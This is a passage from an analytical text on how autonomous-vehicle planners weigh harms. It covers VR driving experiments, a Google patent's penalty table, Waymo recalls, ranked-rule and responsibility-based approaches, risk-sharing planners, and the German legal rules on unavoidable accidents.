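Another way to get weights is to watch what people do. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had 105 people drive a simulated car on a suburban road. Obstacles appeared out of fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one, and the driver could change lanes with the arrow keys but couldn't brake. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

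The researchers then looked for one number per obstacle that would predict these choices. Apart from two small corrections for the lanes themselves, their formula is

probability of driving in the left lane = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_right − V_left))

where V is the value of the obstacle in each lane. A boy came out at 2.76 and a man at 2.12. The difference of 0.64 means that, faced with both, drivers would spare the boy about 65% of the time.

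When drivers had four seconds to decide, this model predicted 91.6% of their choices. A more elaborate model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, predicted 89.3%. It contained a loop in which drivers preferred a goat to a boar, a boar to a deer and a deer to a goat, but such loops were probably noise, since the model predicted worse overall. A much simpler model, with one value for each of five groups (empty lane, objects, animals, single people, and groups of people or animals), predicted 91.2%, almost as many as the first. This supports using a few coarse categories, though Sütfeld and colleagues expect that a larger sample would reveal finer differences.

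Time pressure made the choices much less consistent. With one second to decide, the accuracy of the one-number-per-obstacle model fell to 80.8%. In trials with an empty lane, where hitting the only obstacle was presumably an accident, drivers hit it 2.8% of the time with four seconds to decide and 12.0% with one. Drivers with four seconds leaned slightly towards staying in their lane when the obstacles had similar values, but drivers with one second didn't. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that software can be preferable to people when time is short, which is plausible, since one second is more than most real emergencies allow.

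These results show that people's choices follow a simple order. The fitted values don't supply weights for a cost function, because the gap between two values measures how reliably people spare one obstacle rather than the other, not how much more they value it. If every driver spared a person rather than a bin, the fitted gap would be as large as the software allowed, whether the drivers thought the person mattered ten times as much or a million times as much. The spread of values shrank by half in the one-second trials, but that doesn't mean people value a life less when they have less time to choose.

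To find a ratio, researchers would have to vary the risks. Sütfeld and colleagues give the example of a choice between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person. Someone who finds the two equally bad treats the injury as 20 times as bad as the dog's death. In the experiment, however, every collision was certain.

The sample is another reason for caution, since most participants were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference, and 76 of the 105 were men. The researchers also excluded three people whose choices went against the model more than half the time, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. Some findings rest on very few choices. For example, the model gave men a slightly higher value than women, but in direct comparisons with four seconds to decide, drivers sacrificed the man in four cases out of five.

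The virtual-reality headset seems to matter less in traffic dilemmas than in another moral puzzle. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 70% of people in virtual reality pushed a stranger off a bridge to save five others, compared with about 10% of those who only read about it. For traffic dilemmas, *How does the method change what we measure* reports two studies in which virtual reality and written questions produced largely the same choices. A company could therefore collect such preferences cheaply with written questions. It would still have to decide which preferences to follow, since a car that copied these drivers would favour boys over men.

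### An engineer's table of bad events

Engineers can also simply write the numbers down. A Google patent from before Waymo became a separate company contains a rare public example. Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, imagine a driverless car waiting behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. The car could see the light better from the left-hand lane, but moving there carries risks. For each bad event, the software multiplies a magnitude by a probability to get a penalty:

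| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Getting hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Getting hit from behind by a vehicle in the left-hand lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the middle of the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Losing information from the camera's current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
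| Losing information from another sensor's current position | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Interfering with a planned right turn at the light | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties add up to 8 points if the car isn't planning to turn right and 58 if it is. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes would raise the car's chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points. The car changes lanes only if the gain exceeds the penalties by more than 10, so it moves when it is going straight on (30 − 8 = 22) and stays in its lane when it is planning to turn right.

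This approach can cover things that crash statistics and wage studies never will, such as a blocked camera. Teller and Lombrozo suggest also counting passengers' annoyance and even the time the computer spends on the calculation. Engineers can also adjust a number as soon as they dislike what the car does.

The table's weakness is that only the engineers' sense of proportion ties its numbers to one another. It treats hitting a pedestrian as 2,000 times as bad as missing a turn, so the software would consider a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian as bad as certainly missing a turn. In USDOT's grant values, an hour of a passenger's time is worth $19.40, so a three-minute detour costs 97 cents, and an incapacitating injury is as bad as 1.3 million such detours. By that standard, the table gives the missed turn about 650 times too much weight relative to hitting a pedestrian.

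The same goes for the view of the traffic light. With the other penalties unchanged and no turn planned, the car would still change lanes if the chance of hitting a pedestrian were just under 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. Few people would accept that risk to see a light better while standing still behind a truck. An engineer who entered a penalty of 100,000 might well reject it too, because the penalty looks enormous until somebody works out how much risk it allows.

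Teller and Lombrozo give the details of this scenario as illustrations, and a patent doesn't show what Google used in its cars. But a reasonable-looking set of numbers can easily imply trade-offs that its authors probably never considered.

### A low damage score for a wooden pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. Waymo updated its fleet's software and maps and reported a recall of 672 vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.

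In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

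The filing is better evidence than a patent because it concerns software that was driving on public roads. At least in 2024, Waymo's cars gave objects a score for damage, and a wrong score could contribute to a crash. Waymo did not explain what the score measures, how the software calculates it or how the planner uses it. The score may help the car distinguish objects it can safely drive over, such as a plastic bag, from those it can't. The filing doesn't establish that Waymo's cars rank people against one another, or even that they compare a pole with a parked car.

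Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the software mistook the pole for something softer or recognised it and scored it too low. Either error, in classification or in weighting, would lead the car to hit the pole. The score wasn't the only cause, since by Waymo's account a correct road edge on the map would have prevented the collision. Waymo fixed both the scoring and the map. A spokesperson quoted by The Robot Report called the problem "a mapping and software issue".

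A larger recall two years later involved priorities more directly. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, and on 18 May seven did so in the San Francisco Bay Area by passing between the cones that marked the closure. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributed such events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. A planner should normally avoid hazards, but this one could give that too much weight relative to staying out of a lane where people may be working. Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better and gives them a higher priority over other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, which reduces the harm of a collision even if its other judgements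 are wrong.

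## Weighted costs, ranked rules and shared risk

A company that has set a penalty for each kind of impact still has to decide how to combine the penalties, and different methods can send the car in different directions. Waymo told its regulator that new software gives construction zones a higher priority than other freeway hazards. It could have meant that the software adds up penalties and assigns a larger one to entering a construction zone. It could also have meant that the software applies rules in strict order, so that the car would not enter a construction zone to avoid lesser hazards, however many there were.

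### When one weight dwarfs the rest

A weighted sum lets a gain on one goal make up for a loss on any other, so enough smooth steering or saved time can outweigh some risk to a pedestrian. A designer who dislikes this can raise the weight on pedestrian risk, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that very unequal weights cause problems in the calculation.

Suppose a car's planner has a cost of 1,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for each degree of steering change. It updates the car's path ten times a second, and its estimate of the collision risk shifts slightly each time because the sensors are noisy. A shift of one in 100,000 changes the expected cost by 10, as much as ten degrees of steering change. The car may then steer left and right in response to noise.

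Very unequal weights can also slow down planners that search for the best trajectory instead of scoring a list. A simple search repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction lowers the cost fastest. Suppose the cost is x² + 1,000,000y², where x and y are two adjustable features of the trajectory. Steps short enough not to overshoot in y each reduce the error in x by only about one part in a million, so halving that error takes roughly 700,000 steps. Engineers have much better methods, but unequal weights tend to make those slower or less accurate too, and the planner has only a tenth of a second to choose a trajectory.

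Gerdes and Thornton compare the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. If one penalty is large enough, even a tiny chance of incurring it determines the choice.

### A strict order

Their alternative is the ranking introduced earlier, which puts pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then any other object. They modelled it on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, in which each law gives way to those above it. Asimov's robots must prevent harm to humans, but this car only has to avoid collisions, so it isn't required to sacrifice itself in an accident that would not otherwise have involved it.

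Soft constraints enforce the order, with the largest penalty for breaking the first rule and the smallest for the third. If the penalties are far enough apart, the car in case 1 of the running example hits the bin instead of the pedestrian at any plausible pair of speeds.

Gerdes and Thornton think people might accept the heavy property damage this ranking sometimes causes in return for a clear rule, because such collisions should be rare. But under the same ranking, a car that had to hit one or the other would hit an occupied van at 60 km/h rather than brush a pedestrian at 5 km/h, even though the people in the van would probably be hurt more badly.

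The results are more extreme if the strict order applies to risks instead of predicted collisions. Suppose a planner compares trajectories by the pedestrian's risk of death and considers damage only when those risks are equal. It would choose a trajectory certain to wreck a parked car if that reduced the pedestrian's risk by one in a billion. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth one cent. Even at USDOT's figure of $9,500 for a crash that damages only property, the wreck would cost nearly a million times as much.

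In the running example, a strict order amounts to giving the pedestrian an infinite weight. The car would swerve into a known bin if there were any chance that the object in its lane was a person. Because estimated risks are long decimals that almost never match exactly, the lower-ranked rules would hardly ever affect where the car goes.

Finite penalties avoid this result because they again let the planner trade one risk against another. If the penalty is 1,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for hitting an object, and the planner multiplies each penalty by its probability, the car will hit an object only to remove a risk of more than one in a million of hitting a pedestrian. But such a large ratio brings back the numerical trouble.

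### Ignoring small differences

A designer can keep the strict order and add a tolerance, so that the planner treats two risks as equal if they differ by less than, say, one in a million. This seems an obvious repair, but it can leave the planner with no best trajectory. Here are three invented ones, named by how far they keep from a pedestrian:

| Trajectory | Pedestrian's risk of death | Damage to parked cars |
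|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | $9,000 |
| Middle | 0.8 in a million | $5,000 |
| Near | 1.6 in a million | $1,000 |

Far and Middle differ in safety by no more than the tolerance, so Middle wins by doing less damage. Near beats Middle for the same reason. But Far beats Near on safety because they differ by more than the tolerance, so each trajectory loses to one of the others.

One solution is to count any risk below one in a million as zero. Each trajectory then has its own score, and the planner picks Middle. But just above that threshold, the planner again accepts any disadvantage, however large, for a tiny reduction in risk.

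Another method is to find the lowest available risk, keep every trajectory whose risk is within one in a million of it, and choose the one with the lowest cost. That also gives Middle. But if a lorry blocks Far, the lowest available risk rises to Middle's 0.8 in a million. Near is then within the tolerance, so the planner switches to it and the pedestrian's risk doubles, even though the planner was not going to choose Far.

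A weighted sum at $10 million a life has neither problem. It values a one-in-a-million risk of death at $10 and picks Near, at a total cost of $1,016. Anyone who thinks Near is the wrong choice is objecting to the $10 million figure. A tolerance is also a judgement about how much risk to a pedestrian the car may ignore, though it looks more like a technical setting.

### Leaving part of the order open

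A ranking of rules can leave some pairs unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a driverless-car developer. The method scores each trajectory by how badly it breaks each rule. For a speed limit, the score might be the time the car spends above the limit, so that a car with good reason to speed does so only briefly. For a collision with a person, it might be the energy the impact transfers to the body.

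A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule may outrank another, rank equally with it, or be incomparable to it. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less severely.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle that partly blocks a lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room, taking either a shorter or a longer path. The top rule is not to get stuck. Below it are two rules, keeping to the lane and keeping clear of obstacles, neither of which outranks the other. The lowest rule is to take a short path.

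Stopping ranks last because it breaks the top rule. The shorter way across the boundary ranks above the longer one. But squeezing past is neither better nor worse than crossing the boundary, because squeezing past breaks the clearance rule, crossing breaks the lane rule, and neither rule has been ranked above the other. If a developer then ranks lane keeping above clearance, the car squeezes past, and with the opposite ranking it crosses the boundary.

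Censi and colleagues prove that adding a missing priority, suitably merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference that the rulebook has already settled. A regulator could therefore fix a few priorities and leave the rest to each company. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including details such as not scaring farm animals.

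A partial order leaves some choices open, but developers must make them before the car drives, because the planner needs a full order to pick a trajectory. Ranked rules can also still involve weights, since one permitted way to merge two rules of equal rank is to multiply each score by a constant and add the results. In an experiment with a lane change near a junction, changing that constant changed the car's path.

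A rulebook doesn't by itself prevent the one-cent problem either, because a top rule that measures harm on a continuous scale will override the rules below it for any reduction in harm, however small. By contrast, a trajectory breaks Censi and colleagues' clearance rule only by passing closer to an obstacle than a set distance, and any extra room makes no difference. This is the kind of tolerance that counts small risks as zero, and it suits clearance well because nobody needs a car to pass ten metres from a parked van instead of five.

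### The helmet problem

All of these methods can compare one potential victim with another, and Goodall's example of the car that hits the motorcyclist with the helmet shows how that can backfire. Suppose a crash kills 20% of riders with helmets and 30% of those without. If cars must choose between a rider with a helmet and one without 100 times, always hitting the helmeted rider leads to 20 deaths, compared with 25 if the cars choose at random. Now suppose riders with helmets have 10,000 ordinary crashes over the same period. If only 0.5% of those riders stop wearing helmets because of the cars' policy, 50 of the crashes will involve a rider without a helmet and five more people will die, which cancels out the five lives saved.

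Riders might never react to such a rare danger, so this isn't a prediction, but it shows that a rule can save lives in every crash it governs and still increase deaths overall. The simplest protection is to leave helmets out of the cost function. A ranking by broad categories does this automatically. Some engineers go further and try to avoid comparing victims at all.

### Rules about who is responsible

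One such attempt comes from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), whose aim is that a car should never cause an accident. They don't promise that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

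- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms give the farthest the rear car could travel before stopping, and the last gives the front car's shortest stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

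If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 23 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very cautious assumption about the front car makes normal traffic flow impossible, and they want regulators to help set these values. RSS has no weights for victims, but its parameters still trade safety against mobility.

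Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) makes explicit that each safety proof assumes the other vehicles act responsibly, but a dilemma usually begins when someone has not.

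The fifth rule, on avoiding accidents, matters most in a dilemma but is harder to define precisely. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which translates RSS into formal logic, leaves out this rule and the one on visibility as too vague to formalise.

### Keeping a conflict between the people already in it

Gerdes and his co-authors, working with Ford, developed a related proposal from the duty of care he thinks a car owes everyone on the road. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) begins with the principle that a car may not resolve a conflict with one person by breaching the duty it owes another.

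The remaining principles deal with traffic law. The car may break a specific traffic rule only if doing so is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, obeying would lead to greater harm, and the car still meets its duty of care to others. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules strictly. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may favour keeping traffic moving as long as it creates no unreasonable risk.

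This 2022 position is stricter than the one Gerdes took with Thornton six years earlier, because convenience no longer justifies breaking an explicit rule. They had suggested ranked rules for collisions but ordinary costs for traffic law, since human drivers weigh speed limits and lane markings against convenience. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) tested the effects of such design choices with a real car on a two-lane road with an obstruction and a double yellow line.

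D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the car so that a planner can apply the duty of care. The outermost marks where other road users might force an uncomfortable manoeuvre, the next marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks a collision. They think the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the duty of care requires. If a planner treated too long a distance as a duty, it might rule out a swerve that would have prevented a crash.

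### Where fault is a poor guide

In a simulation by Censi and colleagues, a rule about fault led to a faster collision. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving slowly towards it, and it could not stop in time. When the planner counted all collisions equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When it ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and collided, at a higher speed, with the vehicle coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues say that this second ranking fully captures the concept of RSS.

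The difference in speed there was probably modest, but other cases are harder. Suppose a small child runs in front of the car, which can either brake and hit her at 25 km/h or swerve and scrape an occupied van in the next lane. With the invented constants from the previous section, she has about a 7% chance of a serious injury or worse. If the van driver's chance is 0.1%, then over 1,000 such encounters, braking would seriously injure or kill about 70 children, while swerving would do the same to about one van driver.

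RSS would not require the swerve, because scraping the van would be another accident. The duty-of-care proposal forbids it, because the van driver is not part of the conflict. D'Amato and colleagues compare harms only by whether there is a collision, "independent of severity", so a dented door counts as much as a broken skull. Both the ranking by categories and a simple sum of risks would have the car swerve into the van.

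In his interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes answers such cases by arguing that nobody can know how the people involved will react or what a particular impact will do, so a car can't know enough to compare injuries. He adds that under his approach people who follow the rules have nothing to fear from driverless cars. His argument about uncertainty is persuasive when the estimated harms are close, but much less so when one is 70 times the other, since the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing which harm is greater. A designer could keep most of the proposal and allow an exception for very unequal harms, but would then have to decide how unequal they must be, and that threshold is another weight.

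Neither approach settles what the car should do if two people run out from opposite sides and it can avoid only one. Both people created the conflict and the car owes a duty to both, so the designer needs another rule, such as having the car hit whichever person it would reach at the lower speed.

A smaller difficulty is that the fifth RSS rule, read literally, doesn't require the car to swerve into the bin to avoid the pedestrian, because hitting the bin would also be an accident. The duty-of-care proposal gives a better basis for the swerve, since hitting a bin involves nobody else.

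### Sharing risk among everyone

The planner from the Technical University of Munich, whose harm formula appeared in the previous section, takes the opposite approach and compares everybody's risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* combines four principles in one cost for each trajectory:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

(The preprint prints J_B again in the last term, but the accompanying text shows that J_R belongs there.)

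J_B is the total risk divided by the number of road users. J_E measures inequality as the average difference in risk between every pair of road users. J_M covers the worst case by taking the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and raising it to a power γ of at least 1. Harm runs from 0 to 1, so a larger γ makes this term smaller. J_R reduces the cost of risks to people who bear some responsibility for them.

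Suppose the total-risk weight w_B is 1, and leave the worst case and responsibility aside for now. The planner has two paths past three people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Path B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0 |

Path A has a cost of 0.020 + 0.033w_E and path B has a cost of 0.030, so the two are equal when the equality weight w_E is 0.3. The car takes path A below that weight and path B above it. Switching from A to B raises total risk from 0.06 to 0.09, but it makes the person in the greatest danger safer and the other two less safe.

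Some people would accept that trade, but the equality term can also favour a path that helps nobody. Suppose path B is unavailable and path C gives the three people risks of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.01. Compared with path A, it puts the third person in more danger and makes no one safer. Its J_B is 0.023 and its J_E is 0.027, so the planner chooses it over path A once w_E exceeds 0.5. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. The threshold is half of w_B, the total-risk weight, and it applies to any number of people when a path increases only the safest person's risk and that person remains the safest. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping w_E below half of w_B, or by discarding every path that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

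The worst-case term can also produce odd choices. For example, a planner might have two paths, each of which endangers the same single road user. The first carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with harm 0.9, and the second a 50% chance of a collision with harm 0.3. With equal weights for total risk and the worst case, and γ at 1, the first path costs 0.9 and the second 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45, so the planner would choose the second despite its far higher chance of injury. γ has to reach about 18 before the planner would choose the first.

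### Responsibility and acceptable risk

The responsibility term gives each person a value r, from 0 up to but not including 1. The higher r is, the lower the cost assigned to that person's risk. Breaking traffic rules can raise r. To detect violations, the software calculates the area each road user could physically reach without breaking a rule. If a possible collision lies outside that area but the person could still physically get there, they would have to break a rule to reach it. Even if they break no rules, people in motor vehicles get a small r that depends on the vehicle's mass, because they bring more danger into traffic. A driver who is about to hit someone from behind is also considered responsible.

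If person 2 in the example has an r of 0.5, the discount lowers the cost of path A by 0.0083 and of path B by 0.005. The equality weight at which the car switches to path B rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the car leaves person 2 with the highest risk over a slightly wider range of weights. These figures divide the discount by the number of people, as J_B does, but the preprint's formula for J_R omits that division. With three people, the formula as written would make the total-risk and responsibility terms reward the planner for increasing person 2's risk, though its designers say it must never do so without some benefit.

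They hope the term will discourage pedestrians from stepping out and relying on the car to stop. They also concede that someone running for their life differs from someone who is careless, and that the software can't be expected to know which it has detected. As in the helmet problem, discounting the risk to people in heavy vehicles puts them at a disadvantage for something that protects them. But a heavier car, unlike a helmet, also endangers others, so any incentive to choose a lighter one may be welcome.

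The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk, which acts as a soft constraint. The planner sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses only from the best level available. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind when it can. To choose among valid trajectories, the planner adds up the costs of risk, comfort and travel time. If none is valid, it considers only risk. The limit might also exclude the path with a 50% chance of injury in the worst-case example. Below the limit, however, the planner still weighs a cyclist's risk against the passengers' time.

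### What the simulations found

The comparison described earlier, across 2,000 simulated scenarios, gave the principles equal weights, which puts w_E at twice the level where levelling down becomes possible. The researchers also switched off the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The results therefore show how part of the planner behaves under one illustrative set of weights.

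Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner put other people in less danger than the selfish planner did and exposed its own car to about the same risk. The results were less clear-cut in the few simulated accidents, where total harm to vulnerable road users was about the same with both planners.

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, modified the Munich planner by adding another term for total risk and improving its forecasts. They compared it with the original in 2,000 scenarios from the same collection:

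| | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to everyone else | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to vulnerable road users, included in the row above | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11%. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on their new term may be responsible, but they changed the forecasts at the same time, so the experiment can't confirm this. The increase is also small enough to come from a few accidents. Still, a planner can lower the total while increasing harm to the people with the least protection, which is the reason for including terms other than total risk.

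The Munich researchers leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to be settled by social agreement. This is candid, but much of the ethical content is still missing, because the same formula sends the car down path A or path B depending on a number they don't supply. According to a summary by later researchers, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that some of the principles have lost their original context and can directly oppose one another. Paths A and B are a simple example. One formula can still include all the principles, but somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

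### How much risk the car should take on itself

A planner that counts everyone's risk may have to expose its own passengers to more risk. In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) describes the choice as whether a car should accept a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners that weigh risk differently. The egoistic planner minimises only its own car's risk, which in a weighted sum means giving other people a weight of zero. The altruistic planner minimises only the risk to others, giving its own passengers a weight of zero. The collective planner gives both risks the same weight. Each planner's objectives also included following the intended route at the intended speed.

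The study also treats risk as different for each party to a possible collision. A car may do more damage to a cyclist than the cyclist does to the car, and one party may be better able to predict the other. For example, a driverless car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have an excellent view of that driver, who does not know it is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from its own car's perspective, which misses these differences.

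They tested 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 recorded on a US highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two, assuming low, moderate or high uncertainty among other road users about what the car would do. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't simply be subtracted, but a small increase in the car's own risk generally allowed a larger reduction in risk for others.

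The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put its own car at much greater risk but didn't consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did. Giving passengers no weight is therefore not necessarily the way to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of approaching traffic, while the other two waited. But considering other people's risk didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they couldn't.

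The collective planner was minimising collective risk, so it predictably scored well on that measure. The size of the trade-off is more informative, but it depends on simplifications. The other road users did not react to the car, and the researchers set the uncertainty about them by hand because models that could estimate it are at an early stage. On a real road, a driver who saw the car hesitate might go first, and one who saw it accelerate might brake, so the risks on both sides would change while the planner was still comparing them.

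## What the law already fixes

The law in some markets rules out some of these methods. An egoistic planner, which gives people outside the car no weight, would break both German and European Union rules. German rules also require a car to tell people, animals and things apart, so a planner that ignores categories could not get approval there. But even the German rules don't set any weights, and Britain and the United States leave far more of the order of priority open.

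### Germany's ethics rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission that included lawyers and philosophers, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) set out 20 rules. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) traces which of the rules on unavoidable harm became law.

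Under Rule 7, human life has top priority when a car can't avoid a dangerous situation, so protecting an animal or property may never outweigh protecting a person. Kirchmair expects hardly anyone to disagree. The rule ranks a pedestrian above both a dog and a bin, but it doesn't rank the dog against the bin.

Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. These depend on the actual situation, so the commission thought that nobody could "clearly" standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It reasoned that a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but may not be culpable. A court judges this afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to write a general instruction beforehand.

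German lawyers had discussed such emergencies long before Foot wrote about her tram. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time and can only steer towards one person or another. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight wagon away from a full passenger train and kills three workers on a siding. Neither lawyer thought his driver or official should be punished. Kirchmair points out that they were asking whether to excuse somebody after the event, and that answering this question doesn't tell a legislature what every car should do.

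Rule 9 bans any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Under the same rule, designers may not "offset victims against one another", though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule also forbids people who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't.

### Offsetting victims and reducing injuries

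The ban on offsetting draws on a case about hijacked aircraft. A 2005 law allowed the German armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was going to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* held that the law violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity insofar as it affected innocent people on board, even if they would probably have died soon anyway. The ethics commission concluded from the judgment that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats those sacrificed as mere instruments.

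But the commission also distinguished the car from the aircraft, because a pilot ordered to fire knows who will die, while nobody knows who the victims will be when a programmer writes the software. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, everyone, including the people it later kills, has a reason to want it.

That argument depends heavily on the word "equally". Suppose a country of 60 million people has ten emergencies a year in which a car must kill either five people ahead of it or one person at the side. Staying on course would kill 50 people a year, and swerving would kill 10. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, swerving cuts each person's annual risk from 0.83 to 0.17 in a million, so nobody has a reason to object beforehand.

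Now suppose the five always come from 50 million people who use the roads, and the one always comes from 10 million who keep to the pavements. If cars stay on course, road users face a risk of one in a million and pavement users face none. If cars swerve, the risks are reversed. Swerving still saves 40 lives a year, but the pavement users get nothing in return for their new risk. The commission's rule about people who don't take part in creating the risk would protect them.

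Rule 9 is fairly coherent on this reading. Designers may reduce injuries by methods that make everyone safer, such as braking earlier, but not by moving danger onto bystanders. However, the commission didn't settle on this reading, and Kirchmair reports that its members couldn't agree on a consistent explanation. In one passage of their report, they accept that minimising the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity. In the next, they refuse to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, even when there is no other way to save them. In a third, they suggest that minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in danger, as when a car heading for three people could turn and hit only one or two.

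Kirchmair thinks the hijacked aircraft is a poor model for cars, because a planner compares collision probabilities and estimated harm and doesn't select anyone to be killed. This argument, like the defence of pricing lives, is more convincing for choosing a lane position than for the last second before a crash, when a swerve may be almost certain to hit a particular person.

Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of dignity as a strict ban on offsetting one life against another. Kirchmair argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't prohibit a planner that saves the greater number. If he is right, such a planner could face a constitutional challenge in Germany and still comply with the convention.

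### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

In 2021 the German parliament turned part of this code into law. Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design serves to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
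- If it can't avoid harming one human life or another, it doesn't weight them further by personal characteristics.

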